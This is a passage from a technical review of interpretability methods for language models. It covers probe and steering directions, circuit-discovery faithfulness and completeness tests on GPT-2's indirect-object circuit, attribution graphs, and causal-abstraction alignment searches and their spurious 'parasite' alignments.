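Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average activations with and without the concept, Σ measures how activations vary within each group, and *I* is the identity matrix. With a small λ, the direction gives less weight to variation within the groups, which helps a classifier tell them apart. The direction approaches that of $\mu_1 - \mu_0$, the difference of averages, when λ is very large.

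For both truthfulness and sentiment, in all three models, the best steering direction was closer to the difference of averages than the best probe was. For truthfulness, the best probe steered only 21–64% as strongly as the difference of averages. For sentiment, it steered about equally well, though a direction between the two steered better than either. Sadeghi and Becker attribute much of that exception to having used different texts for probing and steering. They calculated their probes from a formula, so the results may not apply exactly to trained probes.

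Other researchers have measured the angle between directions that detect a property and directions that steer behaviour. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) reports cosine similarities of only 0.01 to 0.09, no higher than chance, between directions that detect which values a text emphasises and the matching steering directions. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) found that a probe on Gemma 2 2B could perfectly separate questions about real entities from questions about invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". Their main detection direction was about 83 degrees from a direction that promotes refusals.

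The evidence for "failed control" is weaker than the title suggests. One detection direction, made from average activations, did reduce refusals when the researchers added it. But the direction at 83 degrees cut made-up answers from about 70% to 40%. In a small trial with 20 invented entities, it produced refusals 85% of the time, compared with 80% for the part of the refusal direction perpendicular to it and 60% at baseline.

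A wide angle between a detector and a steering direction also doesn't show that a behaviour is hard to steer, because many different directions can detect the same thing. Two of the detectors in Galeone and colleagues separated real from invented entities almost perfectly, yet they were about 83 degrees apart.

### AxBench and the reply to it

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared detection and steering on 500 concepts, using two Gemma 2 models. For steering, a language model gave each reply three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

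| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Autoencoder latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder latent chosen for best detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The probe and the difference of averages detected concepts equally well, but the probe steered less than half as well. Choosing latents by how well they detected concepts greatly improved detection but slightly worsened steering. With every method, stronger steering also made the model worse at following instructions. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the autoencoders scored poorly partly because the automatically generated labels often describe single words and miss broader ideas.

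In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) followed up on that weakness. They searched posts from Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts by topic, for latents whose firing matched a tag such as "baseball". They kept the 50 best matches that passed their filters. On several of the sites, these latents steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute, did in AxBench. Prompting still did better.

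Jørgensen and Hansen show that AxBench underrated how well carefully chosen latents can steer a model, but their comparison with LoRA favours the latents. The LoRA score comes from AxBench's original concepts, while the latents' score comes from simpler ones, on which prompting also scored higher. Jørgensen and Hansen also say that AxBench used one steering strength for all latents, but Wu and colleagues report choosing it separately for each concept.

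Jørgensen and Hansen call steering a kind of "controlled damage" and think it is mainly useful for research, where they argue that successful steering confirms a latent's label. Successful steering does give a reason to prefer that label over one based only on the passages where the latent fires. But they fixed latents at whichever value between 100 and 575 worked best, which tests only whether a latent can control behaviour. Steering with the unknown-entity latent also produced behaviour that matched its label, but at natural values the latent barely changed how often the model abstained.

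## What a circuit shows about how a behaviour is produced

Even a feature that a model really uses is only one step in producing a behaviour. To explain the rest, researchers look for a circuit. Most searches go roughly like this:

1. Choose a task, a set of prompts that exercise it, and a measure of success. A common one is the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for a particular wrong one.
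2. Write a corrupted version of each prompt that keeps its form but lacks the information needed to answer.
3. Run the original prompt while replacing one component's activation with its value on the corrupted prompt, an average or zero, and record how far the measure falls.
4. Keep the components or connections that make a large difference.
5. Replace everything outside this circuit at once and see how well the model still performs.

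The last step gives a faithfulness score. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, write it as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(G)$ is the full model's logit difference, $m(C)$ is the value with only the circuit intact, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the value with everything ablated. If these are 3.5, 2.7 and −0.5, the circuit recovers 3.2 of a possible 4 points and scores 0.8. A circuit can score above 1 if the discarded parts were working against the right answer.

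### The indirect-object circuit

In the best-known example, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (*Interpretability in the Wild*, 2022) studied how GPT-2 Small completes the Mary-and-John sentence, where John's name appears twice and Mary's once. Their corrupted prompts used three unrelated names, so no name appeared twice.

They worked backwards from the output using path patching, which replaces a head's output only where it feeds into a chosen later component. They first found "name mover" heads, which attend to Mary and copy her name. They then found the heads that steer the name movers' attention away from John. Those heads depend on earlier ones that detect John's second appearance. Together, the heads find the names, discard the repeated one and output the other.

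The full circuit has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Its average logit difference was 3.10, which is 87% of GPT-2's 3.56. Wang and colleagues calculated this percentage without subtracting an ablated baseline. They left the MLPs in place throughout, so the circuit explains how heads pass information to one another, but not everything the model does to that information.

The researchers also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating Mary's name as well should cause errors. Adding a sentence about Mary raised how often the model preferred John from 0.7% to 23.4%, while adding one about John lowered it to 0.4%. This supports the proposed procedure on prompts not used to find the circuit, although, as the researchers acknowledge, someone could have thought of the test without the circuit.

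### Why sufficiency and necessity can disagree

Keeping only a circuit tests whether it is sufficient for the behaviour, and removing it tests whether it is necessary. These tests can give different results for the same reason that installing and removing a feature can. If a network can produce the right answer with either of two components, A or B, then A is sufficient but not necessary. If the network instead needs both, A is necessary but not sufficient.

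The search method therefore affects what researchers find. If they ablate one component at a time in the first network, neither component seems to matter. If they prune permanently as they go, they discard whichever component they try first and keep the other, which then scores perfectly. If they start from a corrupted run and restore one component at a time, they find both components in the first network but neither in the second.

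Wang and colleagues proposed a completeness test to catch such omissions. It removes the same set of components *K* from the circuit *C* and the full model *M*, and compares their average logit differences *F*:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

This gap should be small for every choice of *K*. If a researcher has found only A in the first network, removing A leaves nothing of the circuit, but the model still works using B.

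The 26-head circuit passed when *K* was a random set of heads or one of its functional groups. But a search for the worst choices of *K* found sets that produced gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit is missing something. A simpler version of the circuit came within 0.1 of the full model's performance, compared with 0.46 for the 26-head circuit, but was easier to show incomplete. A researcher choosing between them by faithfulness alone would have picked the less complete circuit.

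### Compensation after ablation

A circuit may miss components that become active only after researchers damage the model. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers they had identified, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had taken over, and the researchers added eight of these "backup name movers" to the circuit.

Compensation can therefore hide most of what a component does. If a group of heads contributes 3 points to the logit difference and later heads make up 2.8 of them when the group is ablated, the logit difference falls by only 0.2. Path patching can help because it can remove a head's direct effect on the output while holding the other heads' outputs fixed.

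Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, had taught GPT-2 to compensate. *The Hydra Effect* later reported compensation in language models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. A circuit meant to explain an ordinary run could reasonably leave out backup heads, but one meant to predict what happens after an ablation has to include them.

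### How the ablation changes the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, rescored the indirect-object circuit using other reasonable methods, some of which gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. Wang and colleagues had described connections between heads but tested the circuit by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100%.

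The percentage of the model's logit difference that a circuit recovers also depends on whether we average before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 80%, but averaging the two percentages, 50% and 200%, gives 125%. An average can also hide poor matches on individual prompts, and Miller and colleagues found that such mismatches are common for this circuit.

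Some of these differences arise because the choice of ablation method helps define the task. Replacing an activation with its average over similar prompts preserves whatever those prompts have in common, such as the fact that a name should come next. Setting it to zero removes this shared information as well. The first method can therefore find a circuit for choosing *which* name to output, while the second can find one that also causes the model to output a name at all.

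Miller and colleagues showed that the circuit researchers find can depend on how they ablate a model's connections. They studied a tiny transformer whose weights had been compiled from a known program. One connection carried only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Zeroing that connection breaks the program, but replacing its activation with one from another input changes nothing. The first method therefore includes the connection in the circuit and the second leaves it out. Both circuits are correct, for different definitions of the task. Three automated search methods had seemed to miss parts of the true circuit, but they recovered it perfectly once the reference circuit was defined using the same kind of ablation as the search.

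Researchers testing a circuit must also decide which connections to leave intact. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared keeping only a circuit's selected connections with keeping every outgoing connection from its components. For a pared-down circuit, keeping every outgoing connection raised accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points, depending on the model. Much of the resulting accuracy came from connections that the search had rejected.

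### Counting the rivals in small networks

More than one circuit could pass all these tests. In very small networks, researchers can check every candidate. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They ran every possible circuit on its own and found 85 that gave the right answer on all their test data.

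They then asked which logic gates each circuit's neurons could be computing, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit. For example, suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are false, 1 when one is true and 2 when both are. The neuron computes OR if values above 0.5 count as "on", but AND if the cutoff is 1.5.

As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000, although the researchers searched only the sparser circuits. No network in that experiment had exactly one interpretation. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations.

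The totals make the disagreement look greater than it is. Circuits didn't have to be minimal, so two that differed by one superfluous connection were counted separately. The tests were also permissive, since a circuit only had to give the right final answers and an interpretation only had to be consistent with the activations. (Méloux and colleagues also found many answers in a separate search that used interventions to test for alignment with an algorithm.) The experiment shows that these criteria don't guarantee a unique explanation, even with perfect scores and an exhaustive search.

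### Nearly separate circuits in GPT-2

Researchers cannot search a language model exhaustively, but they can deliberately look for other circuits that produce the same behaviour. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found one subgraph of GPT-2 that performs the indirect-object task, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. They required each subgraph to work with all other connections set to zero, and they call this kind of circuit a sheaf.

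| | Subgraph A | Subgraph B |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy when kept alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without it | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two subgraphs share only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the total. Across 20 such searches, average accuracy was 99.6%, and only 11 connections appeared in every subgraph. The researchers found similar pairs for eight other benchmark tasks, with overlaps of 5% to 11%.

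Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 contains several mechanisms for the task, all active in normal operation. But the bottom row of the table makes it unlikely that the model needs only one of subgraphs A and B. About 93% of B's connections lie outside A, yet the model fails when A is removed and everything else is kept. Either the few shared connections are essential to both subgraphs, or the other remaining connections disrupt what is left of B. A subgraph that works in isolation may not do the same job in the intact model.

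Their smallest example is a chain of three connections, from the input through the first MLP and one attention head to the output, which chose the right name 86.7% of the time. The head is number 7 in layer 10, which Wang and colleagues had classified as a *negative* name mover. In the intact model, it attends mainly to Mary, the right answer, and lowers her score. The three-connection version removes the information that determines where the head attends, so the head probably attends to all earlier words about equally. It would then lower John's score more than Mary's, because John appears twice. If so, the three-connection version reaches the right answer by a different method from the intact model, using a head that normally lowers the right answer's score.

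The three connections also illustrate the limits of single ablations. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two cut it to about 31%.

Many different circuits can reproduce a model's choice between two names, but fewer can also reproduce its other predictions. Using another search method, Chen and colleagues found that the least similar pair of circuits shared 6% of their combined connections when circuits only had to pick the right name, and 34% when they had to match GPT-2's probabilities for every possible next token.

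### When one task has several mechanisms

Another problem is that a faithful circuit can hide the fact that a model handles some prompts differently from others. Rai and colleagues showed this by mixing addition problems with an entity-binding task, in which Llama 3.1 8B had to recall what was in a given box, and searching for one circuit.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
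|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit scored at least as well as the specialised ones on both tasks. Fifteen percent of its connections appeared only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 28% in both. A researcher who saw only its scores might have thought it was a single mechanism.

They then looked for the same problem within a task by changing the wording, complexity or subject matter of the prompts. They compared 136 pairs of variants, and in only 43 did each circuit work on the other's prompts. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 neither did. For example, a circuit found in Qwen2.5-7B using prompts about the first item in a list scored 0.93 on those prompts but 0.27 on prompts about the eighth.

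These counts don't show that most variants use separate mechanisms. A transfer counted as a failure if it fell short by more than sampling noise, so some failures may be small. One-way transfer could mean that one circuit contains the other. About three-quarters of the pairs came from the box task. The seven two-way failures are the best evidence of different mechanisms. At a minimum, researchers should not assume that a circuit for one form of a task explains the others.

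Results may carry over even less well between models. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested four tasks on three models that each use about a billion parameters at a time. For each model, Xu identified heads by the attention patterns familiar from earlier circuits and then ablated them. On the indirect-object task, accuracy changed by the following number of percentage points:

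| Model (starting accuracy) | Heads attending to the previous token | Name movers | Heads attending to the repeated name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B (90.4%) | −82 | +7 | −33 |
| OLMo 1B (87.8%) | +6 | −17 | −32 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B (58.6%) | +26 | −18 | +1 |

The most important kind of head differed in each model. The largest drop came from ablating previous-token heads in Pythia. General damage to the model doesn't explain this drop, because ablating the same heads had no effect on Pythia's ability to compare years. The apparent effect of an ablation also depends on the measure. In OLMoE, ablating the heads that attend to the repeated name hardly changed accuracy but cut the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95.

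Different kinds of heads could still carry out similar algorithms, and this experiment doesn't test whether they do. The set-up also needs checking, because Xu reports that GPT-2 Small preferred the right name on only 57% of prompts, whereas Wang and colleagues found that it did so on 99.3% of very similar sentences.

### Different circuits, one mechanism

Bayat Makou and colleagues asked whether circuits that look different must work differently. They used a copying task in which the model sees a sequence of words, then some distractors, then the start of the sequence again, and must supply the next word. The rule stayed the same while the words ranged from rare to common. In each of five Pythia models, they ran three searches for each of four word-frequency bands and a mixed control, extracting 75 circuits in total.

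On average, circuits from different bands shared 37% to 76% of their combined connections, depending on the model. But circuits from repeated searches within a band differed almost as much. In the largest model, 21–27% of connections appeared in all three searches of the same band, yet each circuit worked about as well on the other searches' test data as on its own.

The researchers then took the connections that seemed specific to one band and added them to a core shared by all the circuits. The gain on other bands was 81–97% as large as the gain on the connections' own band, whereas specialised connections should have helped mostly on their own. A broader core of connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy in every model but the smallest.

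A control experiment showed that these methods can detect a real difference in mechanism. The researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to recall a memorised answer after another. In six of the models, ablations confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and recall on MLPs. In those six, the circuits for the two rules overlapped by only 21%, and connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

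A further test, swapping activations between bands, is less informative about how the models work out the answer. The swaps changed the output as expected at least 94% of the time in the four larger models, but they took place at the final token, in roughly the last fifth of the network. The activations there may already contain the answer, in which case swapping them would change the output as expected however the model had worked it out.

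This study shows that a difference in connections is weak evidence of a difference in mechanism, particularly when the results of repeated searches on the same kind of prompt differ as much. It doesn't contradict Rai and colleagues, who changed the form of the task and not just its wording. It also doesn't settle whether the subgraphs in Chen and colleagues' work share a mechanism, because that search was designed to make them differ.

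### Attribution graphs and replacement models

Searching over heads and MLPs does not show what those components represent. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic addressed this in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) by tracing connections between learned latents on a single prompt. They first trained a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder. The transcoder reads the input to each MLP and predicts the outputs of that MLP and later ones. They then replaced the MLPs' outputs with these predictions to form a replacement model.

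For each prompt, they fixed the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values in the original run. They also added error terms to make up for whatever the transcoder got wrong. Each latent's input then becomes a simple sum of contributions from earlier parts of the model, and the contribution of source *s* to target *t* is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is the total weight of the paths from the source to the target. An attribution graph shows the largest of these contributions.

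The error terms guarantee that the replacement model's output matches the original's on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the graph is right. Without them, the best replacement for an 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original only about half the time. Even a perfect match would not show that the two models compute their outputs in the same way.

Researchers therefore have to test the graph on the original model. In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph ran from Dallas through latents for Texas to "Austin". When they replaced the Texas latents' activity with activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This result supports the claim that the original model uses Texas as an intermediate step, but it doesn't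 support every other connection in the graph.

Fixing the attention patterns also leaves out part of the explanation. On the Mary-and-John task, much of the computation directs the name movers' attention to Mary. An attribution graph would show what the heads copied but not how their attention was directed there.

### When "a circuit" may become "the circuit"

The wording of a claim should depend on which alternatives the tests could have exposed:

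| Claim about a model | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| "This circuit can do the task" | It works when researchers ablate everything outside it |
| "The model depends on this circuit" | Removing it from the intact model also destroys the behaviour, and removing other parts of the same size does not |
| "This is the circuit for these prompts" | It also passes completeness tests, and searches designed to find rivals return the same circuit or ones that tests show to be interchangeable |
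| "This is the circuit for the task" | It also works on new forms of the task |

Each claim holds only for the stated measure, ablation and level of detail. The third claim is much harder to establish than the second, since Chen and colleagues' two subgraphs can each perform the task alone, and removing either one breaks it. If a search finds several interchangeable circuits, researchers can report the core that the circuits share and describe the rest as variable.

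By this standard, the 26 heads are one circuit for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small. They failed the hardest completeness test, and later searches found alternative circuits. The claim that the model relies on detecting which name is repeated is better supported, because it correctly predicted what would happen when Mary's name appeared twice.

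## When a network counts as carrying out an algorithm

A network could carry out the algorithm "find the repeated name and output the other one" with many different sets of attention heads. It could also give the same answers by following another algorithm, so good performance doesn't show which one it follows. Researchers test whether a network carries out a simpler algorithm by checking for causal abstraction, a relation that holds when matching interventions on a step of the algorithm and on the corresponding part of the network change both answers in the same way.

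### Swapping the carry

The school method for adding two-digit numbers uses an intermediate value, the carry. It adds the ones digits, sets the carry to 1 if they total more than 9 and to 0 otherwise, and then adds the tens digits and the carry. For 27 + 64, the ones digits total 11, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 91. For 18 + 11, the ones digits total 9, so the carry is 0 and the answer is 29.

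Suppose we run this algorithm on 27 + 64 but give the carry the value it has in 18 + 11. The ones digit is still 1, but the tens digit is now 2 + 6 + 0, so the answer is 81. Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention, with 27 + 64 as the base input and 18 + 11 as the source. If part of a network stores the carry, copying that part's activation from the source run into the base run should also produce 81.

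Copying other variables would produce different answers, so the result indicates what the swap has moved:

| Copied from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 91 |
| The carry | 81 |
| The ones digit of the answer | 99 |
| The total of the tens digits, before the carry | 31 |
| The whole answer | 29 |

The swap must also leave the answer alone when both inputs have the same carry, as 27 + 64 and 35 + 48 do.

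Write *A* for the algorithm, *V* for its variable, *N* for the network and *Z* for the part of the network that supposedly stores *V*. The test requires that, for every base input *b* and source input *s*,

$$N(b;\ Z \leftarrow Z(s)) = A(b;\ V \leftarrow V(s))$$

The share of pairs for which this holds is the interchange intervention accuracy.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives a stricter definition that covers every possible setting of the network's internal values. Nobody can test all of those settings, so researchers use only values that the network computes on real inputs. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) treats this restricted version as a separate, weaker relation. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) defines the relation for a particular dataset of input pairs, so a network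 could implement an algorithm on one dataset and not on another.

### Finding where the network stores a variable

A network may not keep each variable in its own neurons. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that computes "*a* and *b*", where 1 means true and 0 means false. Its two hidden neurons are

$$h_1 = 0.94a - 0.34b, \qquad h_2 = 0.34a + 0.94b$$

and it answers "true" if they add up to more than 1.8. Take *a* = 0, *b* = 1 as the base and *a* = 1, *b* = 1 as the source. Copying the value of *a* should change the answer to "true". Copying $h_1$, which is 0.60 in the source run, gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network still answers "false".

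But the two neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. If we rotate the activations back, swap the first coordinate and rotate forward again, the neurons become 0.60 and 1.28. They add up to 1.88, and the network outputs "true". The network does represent *a* and *b* separately, along directions that don't line up with its neurons.

An alignment map is an invertible function that rewrites the activations in new coordinates, some of which supposedly hold the algorithm's variable. Distributed alignment search, the method that Geiger and colleagues introduced, learns a rotation for this purpose. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) stresses that the network and the algorithm stay fixed during the search. The algorithm supplies the correct answer for each swap, and gradient descent adjusts the rotation until the network gives that answer as often as possible. If one direction *v* of length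 1 holds the variable, the swap changes the base activations $h_b$ to

$$h' = h_b + \left(v \cdot h_s - v \cdot h_b\right) v$$

where $h_s$ is the source's activation vector. The original method needs the researcher to choose how many dimensions the variable occupies. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that learns this as well.

Geiger and colleagues trained a network to determine whether (*w* = *x*) = (*y* = *z*), and aligned it with 100% accuracy to an algorithm that computes the two inner equalities first. They also got 100% accuracy with a language model that determined whether swapping one word for another kept a sentence true. The variable in that algorithm was whether the first word entails the second, as "dog" entails "mammal". They then found that the model's representation of this variable split into separate representations of the two words. Copying both words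 also copies the relation between them, so the model could pass the test without having computed the relation at that point. The representations of the equalities in the first network did not split like this.

### Directions that nothing reads

An alignment search can also succeed by finding a direction that the network does not use in its ordinary computation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies its input *x*. Its three hidden units hold (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is $2h_2 + h_3$. The third unit carries the signal. The first is disconnected, meaning that it has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it could change the output but is 0 for every input.

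With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, swapping along the direction halfway between the first two units, (1, 1, 0)/√2, changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 4 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had copied the third unit from the source. The swap reads the difference between the inputs from the disconnected unit and writes part of it into the dormant one.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small on the Mary-and-John task, where the model uses the position of the repeated name to direct its attention. They learned one direction for this position in an MLP and another in the residual stream just after that MLP. The table gives the percentage by which each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. A value above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

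| Copied from the source run | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that later components read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The entire activation vector | −8% | 123.6% |

(For the residual stream, the middle row counts only what three name-mover heads read.) If the MLP held the position, copying its entire activation vector should have copied the position too, but copying the vector slightly strengthened the right answer. The researchers also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and still found a direction there, and its effect was even stronger.

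Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that a direction can overlap with dimensions that later layers ignore and still be faithful to the computation. Inputs make activations vary along certain directions, and there is no reason to expect those directions to exclude the ignored dimensions. They applied the middle-row test to the third unit of the copying network, which is clearly the right one. The part of its direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping with that vector moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, so the test seems to reject the right unit.

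This calculation works only because the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) is shorter than 1. The formula for the swap assumes a length of 1, and stretching the vector to that length brings the output to 5. (Wu and colleagues mistakenly say that this would make the shortfall worse.) But the stretched version also gives 5 for the illusory direction, since this network's output depends on only one direction. So neither version of the test can pick out the right direction in the copying network, and the reply is correct on that point. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where later components can read up to 768 of the MLP's 3,072 dimensions.

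Wu and colleagues also point out that the MLP direction changed the model's choice of name in only 4.2% of swaps, compared with 74.8% for the residual-stream direction, so anyone using interchange accuracy would have rejected it. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components may share a job, so a component that removes half of the model's preference still matters. In their own search, Wu and colleagues reached 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. The two teams therefore agree about where GPT-2 stores the position of the name, but disagree about whether "illusion" is the right word for what the search found elsewhere.

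A swap, like setting a feature's value, can create activations that no input would produce. For example, no input makes the second unit of the copying network equal 2. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) distinguishes harmless cases, where the unnatural part lies in dimensions that the rest of the network doesn't use, from pernicious ones, where it activates a pathway that is normally inactive.

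### A map that can match anything

Rotations are a choice, because the definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a restriction the test is empty. Some map will align the network with any algorithm for the task, provided that:

1. the possible inputs are countable, as pieces of text are;
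2. every layer gives different inputs different activations;
3. at every layer, each possible output has some activation vector that would produce it;
4. the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order;
5. the network already solves the task.

Roughly, the second condition means that a layer's activations always identify the input, so an unrestricted map can act as a lookup table. With 27 + 64 as the base and 18 + 11 as the source, the map can send the swapped coordinates to any activation vector that makes the network output 81. The third condition guarantees that such a vector exists, so the swap can produce 81 even if nothing in the network corresponds to a carry.

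The proof doesn't show that anyone could learn such a map from a limited number of examples, so Sutter, Minder and colleagues tried to learn one. They used a reversible neural network as the map and a simple algorithm for the Mary-and-John task, with one variable for the order of the names. The map reached nearly perfect interchange accuracy on Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. The theorem doesn't cover this result, because those models don't meet its fifth condition. In a different task, one algorithm stayed at about 50% accuracy with every map they tried, probably because their flexible map was too small.

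### Restricting the map

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. Attention heads and MLPs begin by taking weighted sums of the residual stream, so they can easily read a variable that the model stores linearly. Some evidence also supports the restriction. As a 410-million-parameter Pythia model learned the Mary-and-John task, the accuracy of a linear map rose at roughly the same pace as the model's own performance, while an eight-layer map was nearly perfect from the start. Sutter, Minder and colleagues take this as an intuitive reason to favor linear maps but say they can't justify it formally. The linear map's accuracy sometimes exceeded the model's, so the map may have learned some of the task itself. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) also uses only linear maps, partly so that researchers can compare the size of an edit with the changes that ordinary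 swaps make.

A linear search still assumes that the network stores variables linearly. It will miss a variable stored in some other way, so failure to find an alignment is weak evidence that the variable is absent.

A second option is to prefer the simplest map that works, since a simpler map has less capacity to do the computation itself. The same problem arose with probes, and Hewitt and Liang's control tasks measured how much a probe could memorise. Researchers can also fit the same kind of map to an untrained network and see how well it scores. But nobody has found a principled way to decide how complex a map should be allowed to be.

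The third restriction is to test the map on new inputs, which a lookup table can't handle. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained their flexible map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. This is the best justified of the three restrictions, because anyone who says a network follows an algorithm expects it to do so for other names and numbers. But the result depends on how new the inputs are, as the same maps did well on unseen sentences with familiar names.

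### Parasite features

Linear maps can also find alignments that generalise to new inputs but have nothing to do with how a network works. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine an ordinary English language model with one extra neuron. The neuron is −1 when the subject of the sentence is masculine and +1 when it is feminine, and nothing in the model reads it. The model still chooses "is" or "are" by whether the subject is singular or plural. Yet a swap can make it behave as if it followed an algorithm that chooses the verb by gender, with "is" after "the man" and "are" after "the woman".

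To see how, suppose a second coordinate makes the model say "is" when it is negative and "are" when it is positive. "The man" gives (−1, −2) and "the woman" gives (1, −2), since both are singular. Any linear swap of one coordinate has the form

$$h' = h_b + \left(r \cdot (h_s - h_b)\right) w$$

where *r* is the direction the swap reads and *w* is the direction it writes. With a rotation, *r* and *w* must be the same. The best a rotation can do here is to use the direction halfway between the two axes, which moves "the man" to (0, −1), and the model still says "is". A general linear map requires only that *r · w* = 1. We can read gender with *r* = (1, 0) and write with *w* = (1, 2), which moves "the man" to (1, 2), and the model says "are".

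A theorem in *Parasite Features* generalises this example. Suppose that one direction in a layer separates two kinds of input, with inputs of the same kind much closer together along it than the two kinds are to each other. Suppose also that moving along another direction switches the output between two behaviours. Some invertible linear map will then align the network with an algorithm in which the kind of input controls the behaviour, even if the network never connects the two. A second theorem covers rotations, under stricter conditions. In the example, a rotation would work if the gender neuron ranged from −5 to 5.

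Both theorems also require that the unedited network already give the algorithm's answers, a condition the paper doesn't list. Copying a value from a run on one input into another run on the same input changes nothing, so the model would still output "the woman is" where the silly algorithm requires "are". In that example, researchers can use the map to control the verb, but the network doesn't completely match the algorithm.

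Addition is a more serious case because the model gives the right answers and could plausibly compute a carry. Llama 3.1 8B solves over 99% of two-digit additions, but researchers using rotations had failed to find its carry. Sutter, Yao and colleagues added a small linear map acting on two of the rotated coordinates. Swaps then changed the tens digit as the school method predicts, which by the usual standard meant they had found the carry.

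They then removed the two-dimensional subspace they had found with the map. Accuracy on addition was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for the intact model and 99.12% on average after removing random subspaces of the same size. About 45% of two-digit additions involve a carry, so losing the carry should have lowered accuracy far more. The researchers acknowledge that later layers may have compensated for the removal.

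A second check, which doesn't depend on removal, was to train the same kind of map to make the carry change the answer by some other number, such as 7. For every number from 1 to 9, the swaps worked at least 96.6% of the time. No sensible method of addition adds 7 when the ones digits total more than 9. If the map can produce that result, its success with 10 is poor evidence that the model stores a carry there.

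Testing on new inputs doesn't remove the problem. In another experiment, a map made the topic of a review (food or entertainment) control whether Llama called it positive or negative. On words not used to train the map, swapping the topic raised the probability of the target answer relative to the other answer by a factor of about 37. Rotations aren't always safe in practice either. In GPT-2 Medium, they linked gender to verb number about as well as the more flexible maps did.

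### Telling faithful alignments from spurious ones

Several further tests can expose a spurious alignment, and one is to enlarge the swap. In the copying network, if we copy both the disconnected and the dormant unit from the source, the hidden units become (5, 0, 1) and the output stays at 1. Copying both coordinates of "the woman" into "the man" likewise leaves the verb as "is". A spurious swap works by changing one mixture of the two directions while holding another fixed. Copying the whole plane copies both mixtures, so the effect disappears.

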